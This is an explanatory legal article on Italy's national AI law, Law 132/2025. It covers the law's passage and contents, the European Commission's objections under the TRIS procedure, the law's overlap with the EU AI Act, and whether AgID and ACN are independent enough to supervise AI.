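# Italy's national AI law (Law 132/2025) and the dispute over its fit with the EU AI Act

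## What does Law 132/2025 do, and how was it passed?

Law 132/2025 is Italy's general statute on artificial intelligence. Parliament gave it final approval on 17 September 2025 and it came into force on 10 October, making Italy the first EU member state with a national law on AI as a whole. Its 28 articles set rules for AI in hospitals, workplaces, public offices and courts, create a crime of spreading harmful deepfakes, and name the national bodies that supervise AI. Much of the argument over the law is about supervision, which went mainly to two government agencies, AgID and ACN, while opponents wanted a regulator outside the government's control. An older dispute with the European Commission is about how much room a member state has to legislate in a field the EU has already regulated.

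### The EU law behind it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a regulation, so it binds every member state in full without a national law to bring it into effect, and it outranks national law. The parliamentary dossier on the Italian bill, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) by the Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati, traces this precedence in Italy to a 1984 Constitutional Court judgment. It concludes that an Italian AI law can deal only with what the AI Act leaves uncovered or hands to the member states.

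The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, including some kinds of social scoring and predictive policing based solely on profiling. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. They are lawful if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, robustness and human oversight. Most other systems have light obligations or none. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU if they sell in the EU or their systems affect people there.

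These duties take effect in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the chapters on national authorities, general-purpose models and most penalties on 2 August 2025, according to *Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing by the Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati for an interparliamentary meeting. The high-risk rules were due from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

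Member states are largely responsible for enforcing the AI Act. Article 70 requires each of them to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. The market surveillance authority inspects AI systems once they are on the market, and can order corrections or impose fines.

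Law 132/2025 makes AgID the notifying authority and ACN the market surveillance authority. Software that infers shoppers' moods from their faces illustrates the two roles. Emotion recognition is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, and if the maker has not fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards, it must take the product to an outside certifier (a "notified body"). The certifier examines the technical documentation and the maker's quality management and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. AgID decides beforehand whether the certifier is competent and impartial enough to do this, but does not examine the software itself. Once the product is on sale, ACN can demand the documentation, test the system and order the maker to fix or withdraw it.

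The example is a little unusual, though, because for most listed uses, such as hiring software, the AI Act lets the maker check its own compliance without a certifier. The company is then likely to deal with ACN, the market surveillance authority, but not with AgID. The choice of ACN therefore matters more to most firms than the choice of AgID.

### What the 28 articles contain

The law appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), "provisions and delegations to the government on artificial intelligence". A good part of the text consists of instructions to the government to write further law.

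Articles 1 to 6 set out the law's principles. AI must respect fundamental rights, human decision-making and the freedom of democratic debate. The definitions of an AI system and an AI model come from the AI Act. Under Article 1, the law must be interpreted and applied in line with the AI Act, and under Article 3 it creates no obligations beyond the Act's own for AI systems and general-purpose models. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, while those aged 14 to 17 can consent for themselves to the processing of their data if the information they get is easy to understand. Public bodies may favour suppliers that keep strategic data in data centres in Italy. Article 6 exempts the intelligence services, the armed forces and some police and cybersecurity work from the law when the purpose is national security.

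Articles 7 to 18 set rules for particular sectors. In health care, patients have a right to know that AI is in use, and the decision stays with the doctor. Article 8 lets non-profit bodies, research hospitals and their private partners reuse health data without new consent once they have removed direct identifiers. They must notify the data protection authority and wait thirty days, during which it can block the project. Employers must tell workers when they use AI, and the law creates an observatory at the labour ministry to monitor the effects on jobs. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks, their own intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell clients plainly which systems they use.

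In public administration, a human official remains solely responsible for any decision in which AI played a part. The rules are strictest for the courts, where only judges may interpret the law, weigh facts and evidence, and issue rulings. Until the AI Act fully applies, the justice ministry must authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting AgID and ACN.

Articles 19 to 24 cover national strategy, authorities, funding and delegated powers. The Prime Minister's office drafts a national AI strategy, a committee of ministers approves it at least every two years, and Parliament receives a yearly progress report. The AI Act does not require such a strategy. Article 23 authorises up to one billion euros of investment in AI, cybersecurity and quantum companies.

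One article covers copyright. It protects works made with the help of AI only if they result from the author's own intellectual labour, and it allows text and data mining within the existing limits of copyright law. The criminal provisions in Article 26 took effect without a further decree. Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices of a person without their consent faces one to five years in prison if the material could pass as genuine. Using AI to manipulate markets carries two to seven years, and using it to deceive citizens in the exercise of their political rights carries two to six. For other crimes, the use of AI can count as an aggravating circumstance, for instance when it made the means insidious or the consequences worse.

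The law leaves much to later decrees. Article 24 gave the government twelve months to adapt Italian law to the AI Act through legislative decrees, which the government writes under Parliament's instructions and which have the force of law. Those decrees had to give the authorities the Act's full powers of supervision, inspection and sanction, including inspections without notice. They also had to regulate police use of AI. Further mandates cover new offences for failing to adopt safety measures, the burden of proof in civil claims and, in Article 16, the data and algorithms used for training. Many of ACN's powers therefore still had to be set out in law when it became Italy's AI inspector in October 2025. The main implementing measure, Legislative Decree 179/2026, followed a year later.

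### Article 20: who supervises

Four public bodies matter most here. AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, and ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, are government agencies. AgID is responsible for the digitisation of the public administration, and ACN was created by a 2021 decree-law. The Garante, which enforces data protection law, and AGCOM, which regulates communications and coordinates the EU's Digital Services Act in Italy, are independent authorities, which under Italian law are not subject to the government's political direction.

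Article 20 designates AgID and ACN as "national authorities for artificial intelligence", a title that exists only in Italian law. AgID promotes innovation and the development of AI, and sets the procedures for assessing, accrediting and monitoring the bodies that check AI systems for conformity. ACN supervises AI systems, with powers to inspect and sanction, and promotes AI where cybersecurity is concerned. Together they run regulatory sandboxes, supervised spaces in which developers can build systems that comply with the rules. They first consult the defence ministry on dual-use systems and the justice ministry on systems for the courts.

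The second paragraph makes the designations the AI Act requires. AgID is the notifying authority, and ACN is the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact with the EU institutions.

ACN is the general authority, but the Bank of Italy, CONSOB (which supervises securities markets) and IVASS (which supervises insurance) act as market surveillance authorities under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which leaves AI in regulated financial services to the financial supervisors. The Bank of Italy would therefore normally oversee a bank's credit-scoring system.

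To keep the two agencies in step, the third paragraph sets up a coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office. Its members are the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of that office's Department for Digital Transformation. Senior representatives of the three financial supervisors join when their own matters come up. The Garante and AGCOM have no seat, although the same paragraph obliges the two agencies to cooperate with the independent authorities in general. (Article 19 creates another coordination committee, of ministers, to steer publicly funded bodies working on AI. The two are easy to confuse.)

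The fourth paragraph of Article 20 leaves unchanged the "competences, tasks and powers" of the Garante and of AGCOM in its role as Digital Services Coordinator. The Garante can still act under data protection law against an AI system that misuses personal data, but Article 20 does not make it an authority under the AI Act.

### The route through Parliament

Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024, and the government presented it to the Senate on 20 May, one day before the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval. The printed bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lists two sponsors, Prime Minister Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio.

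Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation at the Prime Minister's office, did much of the work of steering the bill, though he was not a formal sponsor. He represented the government in committee, for example at the session of 16 July 2025 (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). In the final debate, Senator De Priamo of Brothers of Italy, Meloni's party, thanked him for guiding the bill. Arguing for a national law, Butti told the newspaper Avvenire that the AI Act matters but "touches only part" of the issues that AI raises.

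The bill then went through what Fotina, in *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*, called "a tortuous parliamentary journey". During the first reading, the European Commission issued a detailed opinion, its formal warning that a draft may breach EU law. The Senate passed an amended text on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies changed it again and approved it on 25 June. The vote was 136 to 94, with 5 abstentions, according to the Partito Democratico's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Because both houses must pass the same text, the bill went back to the Senate, which approved it on 17 September by 77 to 55, with 2 abstentions, as Alfieri reported in Avvenire. President Sergio Mattarella promulgated the law on 23 September, and it appeared in the official gazette two days later.

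The Chamber made substantive changes to the bill. In the final Senate debate (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025), the rapporteur, Senator Rosa, said these included the clause on the Garante and AGCOM, the ministerial committee in Article 19 and the end of mandatory ethics-committee approval for health research data. The Chamber also deleted a rule that AI systems for public use must run on servers in Italy, leaving only a preference for Italian data centres in public procurement. The opposition split over this. The Partito Democratico took credit for the deletion, arguing that a blanket requirement guaranteed neither transparency nor security, but it wanted stronger protection for strategic data instead. Senator Magni of the Greens and Left Alliance called the deletion a step backwards.

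In the Senate, Brothers of Italy, the League and Forza Italia declared their support for the bill. The Democratic Party, the Five Star Movement, Italia Viva and the Greens and Left Alliance declared their opposition, and a large part of their complaint was about funding. Senator Basso of the Democratic Party said that the law did not allocate a euro, and De Priamo replied that the government had provided a billion. Basso's claim is almost entirely correct as a description of the text, because Article 27 rules out new costs to public finances except for 300,000 euros a year in 2025 and 2026 for foreign ministry pilot projects. The billion comes from an existing venture capital fund.

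Article 20 assigns supervision to existing bodies, and the two with the widest powers are government agencies. Senator Ronzulli of Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, incorrectly told the Senate that the text provided for an independent supervisory body.

### First in what sense

Italy was the first EU country to put principles, sector rules, supervision, copyright and criminal law on AI into a single national act, but it was not the first to name its AI authorities. Spain had set up a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, and Denmark's parliament passed an act in May 2025 that named the Danish authorities under the AI Act. *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* (2025), a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, says that no other EU country had yet added national AI legislation of its own to the AI Act, which is too broad if taken literally. *Il ddl AI è legge*, published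 by the law professors Resta and Riccio (2025) the day after the vote, more carefully says that the Italian law aspires to be the first comprehensive national statute on AI, coordinated with the EU rules.

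## What did the European Commission object to, and does the law still overlap with EU rules?

In August 2024 the Italian government sent its AI bill to the European Commission, as EU law requires for certain kinds of draft rules. In November the Commission issued a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, warning that parts of the bill might breach EU law. The Italian parliament then deleted one article and softened several others. The law that came into force in 2025 is closer to the AI Act than the draft was, but it kept some rules the Commission wanted removed, above all the limits on how lawyers, accountants and other professionals use AI.

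### How the TRIS procedure worked in this case

Directive (EU) 2015/1535 lets the Commission and other member states object to draft national rules that might obstruct the single market. It covers technical rules on products and rules on online services. The Commission publishes the drafts in a database called TRIS.

A government sends the Commission its draft with the reasons for it, and may not adopt it for three months. Meanwhile, the Commission and other member states can send comments, which the government must take into account as far as possible. If they think the draft may create a barrier to free movement, they can instead send a detailed opinion, which extends the wait to four months from notification for online services and six for goods. The government must then report what it proposes to do about the opinion.

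Italy notified its bill on 2 August 2024 (2024/0438/IT). Burelli's *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (2025) and Agrati's *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025), both by EU law scholars at the University of Milan, date the Commission's opinion to 4 November. *AI Legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives 5 November. The earlier date is more likely because 2 November was a Saturday, so the initial three-month waiting period ended on Monday the 4th. The opinion extended the wait to early December, or to early February if the rules had counted as rules on goods. Italy respected the waiting period either way, since the Senate did not vote until 20 March 2025.

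The Commission cannot vote on or veto a national bill, so ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) is wrong to say that it "voted down the bill". A parliament may adopt the text unchanged once the waiting period ends, but the country then risks an infringement case under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. In such a case, the Commission sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can finally take the country to the Court of Justice. The detailed opinion warned Italy of this risk, as Agrati reports, but was not itself a step in an infringement case.

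Under the Court of Justice's judgments in *CIA Security* (1996) and *Unilever Italia* (2000), national courts may not enforce a technical rule against a company if the state failed to notify the Commission of it or adopted it before the required waiting period ended.

### What the opinion covered

The sources disagree about the scope of the opinion. Burelli and Agrati, relying on an annex to the Chamber of Deputies' record for 11 November 2024, say it concerned only Article 5(1)(d) of the draft, on data centres in Italy, and Article 23(1)(b) and (c), on labelling AI content. These were the technical rules Italy had notified. Burelli adds that the Commission did not contest the definition of AI models, because a definition is not formally a technical rule, and did not formally contest the articles on health care and the courts.

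Hogan Lovells' point-by-point summary of the same document lists remarks on all of these, as well as on the professions, penalties and the independence of the authorities. ADVANT Nctm's list is similar but shorter.

The two accounts are probably both right. A detailed opinion in the strict sense can address only the notified technical rules, but the Commission can comment on the rest of a draft at the same time. The Senate's amendments also suggest that it did. According to Hogan Lovells, the Commission advised that patients should be told only that AI was in use, not what its benefits were or how it reached decisions. The Senate deleted exactly those two items, which would be an odd coincidence if the Commission had never raised them.

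The table separates the two kinds of objection. The draft and amended wording comes from Burelli and Agrati, and the remarks come from Hogan Lovells. The two scholars reconstructed some of the reasons for the formal objection on data centres.

| Provision (draft numbering) | Government's draft | Commission's position | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, Art. 5(1)(d) | Public buyers should favour suppliers that keep "critical data" in Italy | Formal objection: it favours Italian sites, and "critical" is too vague | Public buyers *may* favour such suppliers, for "strategic data" |
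| "IA" label, Art. 23(1)(b) and (c) | Visible "IA" mark at the start and end of AI-made content; video platforms must let uploaders declare it | Formal objection: it overlaps with Article 50 of the AI Act and goes further | Deleted |
| AI models, Art. 2 | A separate Italian definition, wider than the AI Act's | Remark: use the EU definitions | Refers to the AI Act |
| Patients, Art. 7(3) | Right to know that AI is in use, its benefits and its decision logic | Remark: limit the duty to the use of AI | Right to know that AI is in use |
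| Professions, Art. 12 | AI "permitted" only for supporting tasks | Remark: remove limits on systems that are not high-risk | AI "aimed" only at supporting tasks (now Art. 13) |
| Courts, Art. 14 | AI only for organising work and for legal research | Remark: allow AI that does not harm fundamental rights | Judges keep every decision on law, facts, evidence and rulings (now Art. 15) |

The Senate cut back the provision for patients as the Commission had advised, and the final text probably also resolves the issue of courts, at least in part. ADVANT Nctm was therefore too harsh when it wrote, the day after the Senate's vote, that Parliament had resolved only the issue of definitions. The AI Act treats systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, so they are lawful under conditions. The draft Italian law excluded most of these systems, while the final text only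 reserves the decision for the judge, a principle also found in a recital of the AI Act. However, the justice ministry must authorise AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act fully applies, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has probably lengthened that period.

The change on data centres is smaller than it looks. Agrati points out that allowing officials to prefer Italian sites still encourages them to treat companies differently by location. A 2018 EU regulation on non-personal data already forbids member states to hinder the processing of such data elsewhere in the EU, including in public procurement, unless public security justifies it. Three Senate amendments noted by Burelli would have fixed the problem by adding "or of a member state of the European Union" after "national territory". The Senate instead adopted wording that refers only to Italy, and the Chamber kept it.

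This procurement preference is separate from the server-location rule that the Chamber deleted. That rule was an obligation, and Italy had not notified it as a technical rule.

### Why a member state may not repeat or tighten an EU regulation

EU regulations take effect without national laws, so the Court of Justice has long held that a member state may not reproduce them in its own statutes. In one of the early cases, brought against Italy, the Court found in 1973 that copying provisions of EU regulations into Italian law had created uncertainty about what kind of law they were and when they took effect.

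The objection is partly practical. *Principi e finalità della legge italiana* (Burelli, 2026), a commentary on Article 1, explains that people who think a rule is Italian may not realise they can rely on the EU regulation against a conflicting Italian law. A member state may still pass measures to implement a regulation if they do not obstruct its direct application, do not conceal that the rule comes from the EU, and stay within whatever discretion the regulation leaves to member states. The Court repeated these conditions in *Commission v Denmark* (2018).

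Gold-plating means adding national duties to those an EU law already imposes. Whether it is unlawful depends on how completely the EU law harmonises the field. Complete, or "maximum", harmonisation bars member states from adding anything within that field, whereas minimum harmonisation sets a floor that they may exceed. Hogan Lovells calls the AI Act a maximum harmonisation measure without qualification. Burelli is more cautious, arguing that the choice of a regulation suggests maximum harmonisation, but that the Act leaves too many matters to the member states for its harmonisation to be strictly maximum.

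The AI Act (Parlamento europeo e Consiglio, *Regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024) gives some support to both views. Under its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. Several articles do allow this. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, so the Italian duty to tell workers about AI at work is unlikely to conflict with the Act. Article 50(6) preserves other transparency duties that national law places on deployers (those who use AI systems professionally). Neither Burelli nor Agrati discusses this clause, although it supports the Italian provisions that require doctors or lawyers to disclose their use of AI.

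### The label that went and the limit that stayed

If an Italian broadcaster showed a realistic AI reconstruction of a train crash, Article 50 of the AI Act would require the company that makes the image generator to ensure that software can detect the output as artificial. The broadcaster would have to disclose that the scene is artificial if it could pass as real, but the Article does not prescribe a particular logo. Article 23 of the Italian draft would have required a visible mark with the letters "IA" at the start and end of the broadcast, or spoken announcements for audio. A French company distributing the same programme across the EU would have needed a separate version for Italy.

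Burelli had written that deleting this label could not be put off, and Agrati calls the removal of Article 23 the Senate's most significant change. The legal case against the label was strong but not conclusive, because Italy could have argued that a broadcaster's label was one of the national transparency duties that Article 50(6) preserves. Italy would then have had to explain why a compulsory Italian acronym was a proportionate burden on services from other member states.

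The limits on professionals are a harder case, and they remain in the law. An accountant who drafts a tax opinion with a general chatbot is not using a high-risk system, and the AI Act does not restrict how much of the draft the chatbot may write. Under the Italian law, the accountant may use AI only for supporting tasks, must do most of the intellectual work, and must tell the client which AI system they used. The Senate replaced "permitted for" with "aimed at" in this article. Agrati sees the new wording as somewhat more permissive, but it is hard to think of anything the accountant could do under the new wording that the old wording ruled out.

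Two of these duties have a reasonable defence. Disclosure to the client fits within Article 50(6), and the supporting-tasks rule can be defended as professional ethics, which member states regulate themselves. But the first recital of the AI Act covers restrictions on *use*, and a rule that the human contribution must always predominate looks very much like one. That rule is the provision in the table most open to challenge.

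### Is the law superfluous?

Burelli concluded in 2025 that the parts of the bill examined would be superfluous even if they did not conflict with EU law, and that the bill's purpose was mainly political. The AI Act has few detailed rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals and courts, and the argument depends on how one interprets that. Burelli reasons that the Act applies to AI in every sector it does not expressly exclude, so if it places few duties on an ordinary chatbot in a law office, that is a choice Italy may not reverse. A defender of the Italian law would instead see a gap for national law to fill.

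Agrati is more worried about how the law will work in practice. Italy legislated before the Commission had adopted most of the measures that will fill in the AI Act's details, so the law may have been "already old" from the start. Officials will tend to apply the Italian text first because it is closer to hand. Unlike judges, they cannot ask the Court of Justice how to resolve a conflict, so the companies and citizens affected would have to go to court to have it resolved.

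The law itself contains the main answer to these objections. Article 1(2) requires it to be interpreted in line with the AI Act, which it names, whereas the government's draft had referred only to EU law in general. Article 3(5) rules out added obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models. A parliamentary briefing of December 2025, which Burelli quotes in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana* (2026), likewise describes the law's purpose as setting principles, allocating responsibilities and delegating powers, rather than adding layers of compliance.

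Article 1(2) helps where the Italian text is ambiguous, and it means that later changes to the AI Act also affect how the Italian law is read, but it cannot remove a clear conflict. Article 3(5) is harder to take literally, since the law clearly gives employers, doctors and professionals new duties. It makes sense only if "obligations for AI systems" means duties attached to the product and not those of the people using it. On that reading, it protects software makers from additional Italian duties but does not protect professionals who use the software, such as accountants.

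Burelli argues that Article 1(2), which requires compliance with the AI Act, is redundant because the Act already outranks Italian law, and that the clause may suggest the Act applies because the Italian Parliament agreed to it. This is a fair point about drafting, but Italy deserves little blame for the clause because, according to Hogan Lovells, the Commission had asked for an explicit reference to the AI Act and direct use of its definitions.

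The Italian law's reference to EU definitions did create minor confusion. The AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and the Italian law applies that definition to "AI model", then uses both terms. Burelli is more troubled by the law's broad definition of "data", which is absent from the AI Act and, in Burelli's view, inconsistent with EU data protection law. But its wording matches the definition in two other EU regulations, the Data Governance Act and the Data Act. The better objection is that Italy didn't need to repeat it.

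Parts of the law are also not "superfluous". The AI Act itself requires member states to name authorities and set penalties. It creates no crimes, and Italy's deepfake offence and copyright article do not restate it.

### The test of Legislative Decree 160/2026

The Italian government has since used some of the powers the law delegated to it. In June 2026 the cabinet approved two draft decrees. According to Legance's *Italy* (2026), they cover supervision, training, AI in public administration and policing, and civil liability. Legislative Decree 160/2026, dated 9 September, covers police biometrics, crimes and civil liability. These subjects relate to EU law in quite different ways.

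The charge of redundancy is weakest for police biometrics. The AI Act bans real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Under Article 5(5), those exceptions are available only in a country whose own law authorises them and sets out how the police obtain permission, so Italian police could not lawfully use them without a national law. Member states may also adopt stricter rules than the Act's.

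The criminal provisions carry more risk of overlap. Burelli had called the original mandate on unlawful uses of AI perhaps redundant, since the AI Act leaves member states only the rules on penalties in that field. Hogan Lovells reports a similar remark by the Commission. The objection is persuasive for crimes of failing to adopt safety measures, which Article 24 of Law 132/2025 asked the government to create. A company that neglects the safety of a high-risk system may already owe a fine under the AI Act. If an Italian prosecutor charges it for the same failure, the courts will have to decide whether the crime is a permissible penalty or imposes a second set of duties. The decree also affects corporate liability for crimes, according to ADVANT Nctm, so the question matters to companies as well as individuals. Crimes of fraud or violence committed with AI do not raise this problem, because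 the AI Act does not deal with them.

The EU has no general law on civil liability for AI that Italy could duplicate, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. Italy can therefore ease the burden of proof for people who claim that someone used AI negligently. It has much less freedom over claims that software was defective, because the new Product Liability Directive covers them and forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. That directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

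### Later notifications and the risk of an infringement case

It is unclear whether Italy notified the amended bill or the 2026 decrees under the TRIS procedure. A government must notify a draft again only if its changes significantly widen the scope, add requirements or make them stricter. Deleting the label and softening the procurement clause did none of these. The server rule might well have required notification if it had stayed in the bill.

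Italy still uses the procedure for AI. On 31 March 2026 it notified AgID's guidelines for public bodies, which the European Commission lists in TRIS as *Guidelines for the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public administration* (2026). The Commission marked the notification as not starting a waiting period. The police rules fall under a separate notification duty in the AI Act, which requires a member state to send the Commission its rules on real-time biometric identification within thirty days of adopting them.

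Agrati wrote in July 2025 that the amendments had not removed the risk of an infringement case. No case over Law 132/2025 was publicly known by early December 2026, and Burelli, who criticised the law's first two articles in commentaries that year, did not mention one. But the Commission has no deadline for opening a case, and private parties do not have to wait for it to act. For example, an accountant facing discipline for relying too heavily on AI could argue in an Italian court that the AI Act overrides the national limit, and the court could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

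## Are AgID and ACN independent enough for the AI Act?

AgID and ACN are probably independent enough to oversee most AI systems, but they are not independent enough for high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. The AI Act has a general rule on independence for all national authorities and a much stricter one for those four fields. The Italian government appoints the heads of both agencies and directs their work, which the general rule arguably allows but the stricter one does not. Critics of Law 132/2025 say that even the general rule excludes government agencies, citing the European Commission's remarks on the draft.

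### What the AI Act requires

Article 70(1) requires every notifying authority and market surveillance authority to exercise its powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties. A state that respects these principles may divide the tasks among authorities as it likes. The article does not specify who may appoint the head of an authority or whether a minister may give the authority instructions. Article 70(3) also requires authorities to have adequate funding and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

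Article 74(8) sets a stricter rule for high-risk systems used in policing, migration and border control, the administration of justice and elections, including biometric systems used for these purposes. Member states must assign market surveillance of these systems to either a data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive. That directive, (EU) 2016/680, protects personal data in policing and criminal justice.

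Under the Directive, members of the authority may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body must appoint them through a transparent procedure, for at least four years. They can lose their posts early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the job's requirements. The authority must choose its own staff, who answer only to its members, and must have sufficient resources and a separate, public budget.

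Facial recognition software that police use to identify a suspect therefore needs a supervisor that meets the Directive's conditions. Software that helps a public office decide who receives a welfare benefit is also high-risk, but Article 74(8) does not cover it, so only the general rule applies to its supervisor.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 but did not change Article 70(1) or Article 74(8), as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

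### What did the Commission say about independence?

The Commission raised independence in its detailed opinion of November 2024. The Senate's EU policies committee summarised the remark in an opinion of 27 November, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). According to the committee, the Commission said that the national authorities must be as independent as the Law Enforcement Directive requires data protection authorities to be in police work, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes. A week earlier, the committee had found no conflict between the bill and EU law. On 27 November, it cleared the proposed amendments on the assumption that Parliament would respect the Commission's opinion.

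The remark was probably a comment and not a formal objection, since neither Burelli nor Agrati mentions independence among the breaches.

The Digital Human Rights Network, a coalition of Italian civil society groups formed in October 2024, reads the remark broadly. Its members include Amnesty International Italia, Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, the last three of which wrote *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell’Autorità Nazionale per l’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025). In an addendum of January 2025, the network argued that the Commission had applied the Directive's conditions to Italy's AI authorities in general, and that AgID and ACN could not meet them. Two law professors, Rabitti and Bassan (2024), take a similar view in *L’applicazione dell’AI Act in Italia e la tutela del consumatore*. They describe the remark as setting a "floor" of independence that Italy must guarantee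 both formally and in substance.

The narrower reading is that the Commission was only restating Article 74(8), and the wording of the Senate's summary supports it. The Directive deals with policing and criminal justice, and has no rules on elections or asylum. Article 74(8) covers both alongside policing and the courts, and recital 159 of the AI Act lists these fields in almost the same words as the Senate committee. The broad reading would also make Article 74(8) largely pointless, because the Act would not need to impose the Directive's conditions separately for four fields if every AI authority already had to meet them.

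The committee's sentence is considerably more likely to concern only the authorities that supervise the police or the courts, but some doubt remains because it refers to the national authorities without that limit. ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial intelligence bill first approval by the Senate* reports that the Commission considered AgID and ACN unable to ensure full independence because they were governmental. That claim goes well beyond the Senate's record. Hogan Lovells says only that the Commission stressed the need for independent authorities.

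Even on the narrower reading, the draft law was defective because it put ACN in charge of supervising AI without an exception for policing, borders, courts or elections. Parliament did not add one to Law 132/2025. The government proposed one in its 2026 draft implementing decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, which named the Garante for the uses in Article 74(8). The delay probably did little harm, since the duties for these high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

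### How much control does the government have?

Decree-Law 83/2012 established AgID, and Decree-Law 82/2021 established ACN. The table compares the main rules in these decrees, and the agencies' roles under Law 132/2025, with the Directive's conditions.

| | AgID | ACN | Does this meet the Directive's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment of the head | Prime Minister or a delegated minister, after a public call for candidates | Prime Minister, after a cabinet decision; parliamentary committees receive advance notice | Possibly: governments may appoint, if the procedure is transparent |
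| Term | Three years | Up to four years, renewable for up to four more | No: the minimum is four years |
| Removal | No protection comparable to the Directive's | Prime Minister may dismiss the head; the statute lists no grounds | No |
| Directions | Prime Minister or a delegated minister supervises the agency | Prime Minister directs cybersecurity policy and issues directives | No |
| Budget | Own budget, subject to government approval | Own budget; the Prime Minister determines the annual need and the budget law provides the money | Partly: the budgets are separate, but the government has a large say |
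| Own interest in AI | Promotes AI innovation and development | Promotes AI for cybersecurity and uses it in national security work | Doubtful: members may not do anything incompatible with their duties |

The network's list of the Directive's conditions leaves out the four-year minimum term and the limits on dismissal. The two agencies' failures on these points are among their clearest and are easier to prove than political influence. Government appointment is a weaker objection because the Directive expressly permits it, though critics often emphasise it.

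AgID's budget shows how close the agency is to the government. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation who later steered the AI bill, approved its 2024–26 budget by decree in March 2024, according to the Italian Senate.

The same parliamentary papers point to a shortage of resources. The government told the Senate's budget committee that both agencies could take on their AI duties with existing staff and equipment, but also that AgID had already committed all its reserves to other work. An authority with too few inspectors would struggle to comply with Article 70(3) however independent it was, and would depend more on the government for extra money.

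### Does Article 70 allow a government agency?

Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes argue that "independently" in Article 70 refers to the Italian category of independent authorities, such as the Garante, the competition authority and the anti-corruption authority. On this view, government agencies cannot qualify, however fairly their officials behave, because the agencies exist to carry out government policy. *Il sistema di vigilanza sull’applicazione dell’AI Act* (2024), an article on the Act's supervisory system, likewise describes the choice under Article 70 as one between a new AI authority and an existing independent one.

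Critics also argue from the purpose of the AI Act. Garante Privacy (2024), the data protection authority, wrote in March that the independence requirement follows directly from the "constitutional" dimension of the EU rules. The Act protects people's fundamental rights against public bodies as well as companies, and a government agency may be reluctant to act against a ministry.

EU case law also gives the critics some support. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), a case about data protection authorities, the Court of Justice said that independence, for a public body, normally means freedom from instructions and pressure. The critics can also point to Article 97 of the Italian Constitution, which already requires all public administration to be impartial. Rabitti and Bassan note that the AI Act requires independence in addition to impartiality, so the word "independently" presumably demands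 something more.

The main reply is that Article 70 regulates how authorities use their powers and does not prescribe a type of institution. The Italian category cannot settle the question, because terms in an EU regulation normally have the same meaning in every member state. Article 70 also does not require the "complete independence" that the data protection rules in the 2010 case required. Recital 159 uses that phrase, but for the supervisors of biometric systems in policing, migration, justice and elections.

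The best argument for the Italian government's choice comes from product safety law, where wording like Article 70's was already in use. The EU's 2008 regulation on market surveillance, (EC) No 765/2008, required product inspectors to work "independently, impartially and without bias", and many of those inspectors worked for ministries. Article 74(3) of the AI Act makes such product safety authorities the default supervisors of AI in regulated products, such as machinery and toys. If Article 70 excluded government bodies, it would disqualify authorities that Article 74(3) makes supervisors by default.

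A weaker argument is based on a comparison with the AI Office, the EU's own AI supervisor. Rabitti and Bassan call Italy's model partly consistent with the EU's because the AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. But the EU treaties forbid Commission members from taking instructions from any government, and the heads of AgID and ACN lack that protection.

Article 70 probably allows a government agency to supervise AI, but it should not allow the government to decide the agency's individual cases. Suppose ACN found that a ministry's welfare software breached the AI Act, and the Prime Minister's office asked it to drop the case. Article 70 would require ACN to continue. Yet neither agency's founding statute expressly forbids such a request, and the Prime Minister could dismiss an ACN director who refused it. Italy could remove much of this risk without creating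 a new authority, by banning instructions in individual AI cases and limiting the grounds for dismissal.

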